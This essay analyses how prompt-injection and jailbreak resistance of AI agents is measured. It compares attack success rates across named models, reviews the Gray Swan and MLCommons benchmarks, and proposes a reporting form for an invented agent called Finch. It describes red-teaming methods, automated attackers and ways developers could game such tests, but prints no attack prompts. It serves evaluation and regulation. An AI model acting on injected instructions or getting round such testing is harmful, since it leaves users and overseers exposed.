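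Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 uses a newer version of the benchmark, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on many models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark, the best rival model | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
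| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This table is much better evidence than two rates from different tests, because the attacks and the number of attempts were the same for every model. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have had them. If so, the table understates Claude's lead. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because competitors had developed some of the attacks against that model.

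The results for the three GPT-5.6 models are the clearest evidence that a common test is needed. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was the safest of the three in those tests but the least safe in Anthropic's table. Both rankings could be correct, because the attacks were different and OpenAI's rates are averages over attempts. But a developer that could choose between the tests could advertise the result that favored the model it wanted to sell.

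Even two tests from Gray Swan can give different rates for the same model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.0%, while Anthropic's table lists it at 20.0%. Sol's results on both tests can be used to estimate how Astra would compare with the other models in Anthropic's table. Astra's rate in OpenAI's card was 8.5%, or 31% of Sol's. If that ratio held on the newer benchmark that Anthropic used, Astra would score about 6.3%, which is worse than Opus 5 but much better than Muse Spark. The estimate is rough because Astra had safeguards and Sol may not have.

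Anthropic chose to publish a comparison it had won, and outsiders can't know whether it would have published a loss. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), then copied the comparison without the warning about rivals' public services. Under a mandate, the tester or the regulator should publish the table, with such warnings beside the figures.

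### Attacks that developers can't see in advance

MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 doesn't cover agents or prompt injection, but its rules remove many of the choices a developer would otherwise make. According to Maple and colleagues, MLCommons ranked open models by their downloads over the previous month and selected at most one from each company in each of two size classes. It gave developers 14 days' notice and let them decline publication only if the model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking. No developer declined.

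MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train against them. It also hides the exact make-up of its automated judge, because a developer could otherwise train a model specifically to score well with it. Authorised auditors can see the prompts, responses and scores, which is a reasonable compromise because it lets outsiders check the work without making the test public.

But the secrecy isn't complete. The jailbreaks were built from 264 harmful requests in a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer could have trained on them. Maple and colleagues also used three models to choose the strongest version of each attack, and one of those models was also in the final test. They disclose this overlap, which could have made that model look worse.

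They also publish their judge's error rates. On a sample that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because such a judge would flag 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe, and the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled sample was presumably harder to judge. Any agent test could have this problem, so developers should say which responses they used to measure a judge's errors.

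MLCommons withheld most breakdowns by model because it couldn't yet state their margins of error. Withholding such results is responsible when publication is voluntary, but under a mandate it would give developers a reason to keep their measurements imprecise. A regulator should therefore publish uncertain results and label them as uncertain.

Attacks have to change as well as stay secret. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that real attackers keep adapting to new targets and defences. Gray Swan plans a new round every quarter. Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues propose automatically building injection tests from existing tests of agents' usefulness, which developers update more often. One such usefulness test, Terminal-Bench, had two new versions in July and August 2026.

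Renewing the attacks makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next, as happens when doctors retire an old quality measure. The tester can solve most of this by running a few older agents on each new set of attacks. Retired attacks cost little to store and rerun, so a regulator could occasionally use them to check that an agent hasn't become vulnerable to them again.

### What could go wrong with a shared test

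Keeping attacks hidden doesn't stop developers from training for the test. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models so that they can build defences, and next quarter's attacks may resemble this quarter's. This feedback helps users even if it inflates the score. MLCommons's *Technical Users* describes a practice version of its safety benchmark that contains about half of the full set of prompts. Developers can use the practice results internally but can't publish them under MLCommons's name. MLCommons presents its policy as a balance between fair notice and up-to-date coverage.

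A regulator could use such a practice set to detect overfitting. If attackers succeed 2% of the time with attacks from the practice half and 9% with equally hard attacks from the unseen half, the developer has probably trained its agent for the practice set. This check requires the practice half to be a random sample, as MLCommons's is.

Developers also helped design the competition. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and its model then had the lowest attack success rate. Meta helped develop scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The two government institutes also commented on the scoring and the scenarios. I see no evidence that Anthropic tilted the test, but a company that suggests scenarios will tend to think of problems it has already worked on. Developers also know how people use their agents, and a test written without them might be unrealistic. Under a mandate,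 developers could propose scenarios while an independent body chose among them.

A shared test would also depend on very few testers. Gray Swan ran the competition, built the benchmark and tested Astra for OpenAI. It also supplies Shade, the automated attacker that Anthropic uses for its coding and computer-use tests. Because it sells monitoring and protection for agents, it has a commercial interest both in showing that agents are vulnerable and in keeping developers as customers. VentureBeat lists the UK institute and the evaluation company Apollo among outside testers for both Anthropic and Google. If one tester overlooks a kind of attack, several developers' attack success rates could be too low. Rotating testers and letting independent researchers submit attacks would help.

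Outside testers also need proper access. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, and even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether it or a lesser model was answering. A mandate would need to require developers to tell testers which model handled each request.

Cost is a smaller problem for fixed attacks than for human attackers. If each run cost 50 cents, one pass through 1,130 attacks would cost $565, and 15 passes about $8,500. The competition's prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, but this leaves out staff, computing and the time of participants who won nothing. These costs would be negligible for a large developer but might matter to a start-up with five employees. The regulator could run the common test free of charge and require human attackers only for widely used agents.

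The attacks would be valuable to criminals. One that beats the strongest model will probably beat others, so a leak from a shared suite could do more damage than a leak from one company's test. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, and all of them had worked on Qwen's model but not on any of the closed models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends reporting methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but withholding details that could help attackers.

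### A one-page reporting form

The form below is for Finch, an invented agent that works in a browser and an inbox and can run on either of two models. An outside tester ran the common suite, with 100 scenarios per surface and 15 attempts at each. Human attackers then adapted their attacks to Finch, with 20 scenarios per surface and 200 attempts at each. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

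| Surface and model | Common suite, no safeguards | Common suite, safeguards on | Adaptive attacks, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, main model | 16.0%; 42 of 100 | 2.0%; 9 of 100 | 5.5%; 8 of 20 |
| Email, main model | 20.0%; 51 of 100 | 4.0%; 14 of 100 | 12.0%; 11 of 20 |
| Browser, cheaper model | 30.0%; 63 of 100 | 5.0%; 19 of 100 | Not tested: booked for June |
| Email, cheaper model | Not tested: no reason given | Not tested: no reason given | Not tested: no reason given |

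Under the bare mandate, Finch's developer could have published the 2.0% and nothing else. The rest of the page explains how the testers got the figures. The last two columns wouldn't be on the form. They show what selective testing each line blocks and what a developer could still do.

| Line | Finch's entry | Blocks | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Finch 3.2, default settings, filters of 4 March | Testing a specially hardened version | Weakening the filters after the test |
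| Surfaces and models | All those on sale, with reasons for blanks | Leaving out weak products unnoticed | Leaving a blank and accepting the suspicion |
| Common suite | Spring round, hidden attacks, chosen by the regulator | Easy attacks, or a convenient number of attempts | Training for attacks like last round's |
| Reference agent | Last year's Finch on the same browser suite, safeguards on: 6.0% of attempts | Presenting an easier round as progress | Little, if the tester chooses the agent |
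| Adaptive attackers | Six people from an outside firm, ten days, attacking this version | Relying on attacks made for another model | Hiring weak attackers |
| Success rule | Software checks the action. In 500 attempts also scored by people, it missed 2% of successes | Lenient scoring | Harms that the software doesn't look for |
| Runs left out | 12 crashes, all repeated | Discarding successes as malfunctions | Little, if an auditor reads the logs |
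| Earlier runs | Three practice runs in the browser, safeguards on: 3.1%, 2.6% and 1.9% | Hiding how often the developer practised | Private practice on home-made copies |
| Interests | The regulator pays the tester, which also sells Finch's developer monitoring software | Undisclosed ties | Disclosed ties that still affect the result |

The form has no field for how difficult the developer considers its attacks, so a developer would gain nothing by describing them as expert-level. It also omits an overall average attack success rate, because a developer could lower that average by adding scenarios on the surface where its agent best resists attacks.

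The two most important openings in the table are that a developer could train Finch to resist the common suite without making it much safer, or could hire attackers who aren't very good. The adaptive results would help reveal narrow training, but only if the attackers were competent. To check that, the tester could have the same people spend a day attacking last year's Finch, which has known weaknesses. If they rarely succeeded, a low attack success rate against the new version would be weak evidence that it is safe.
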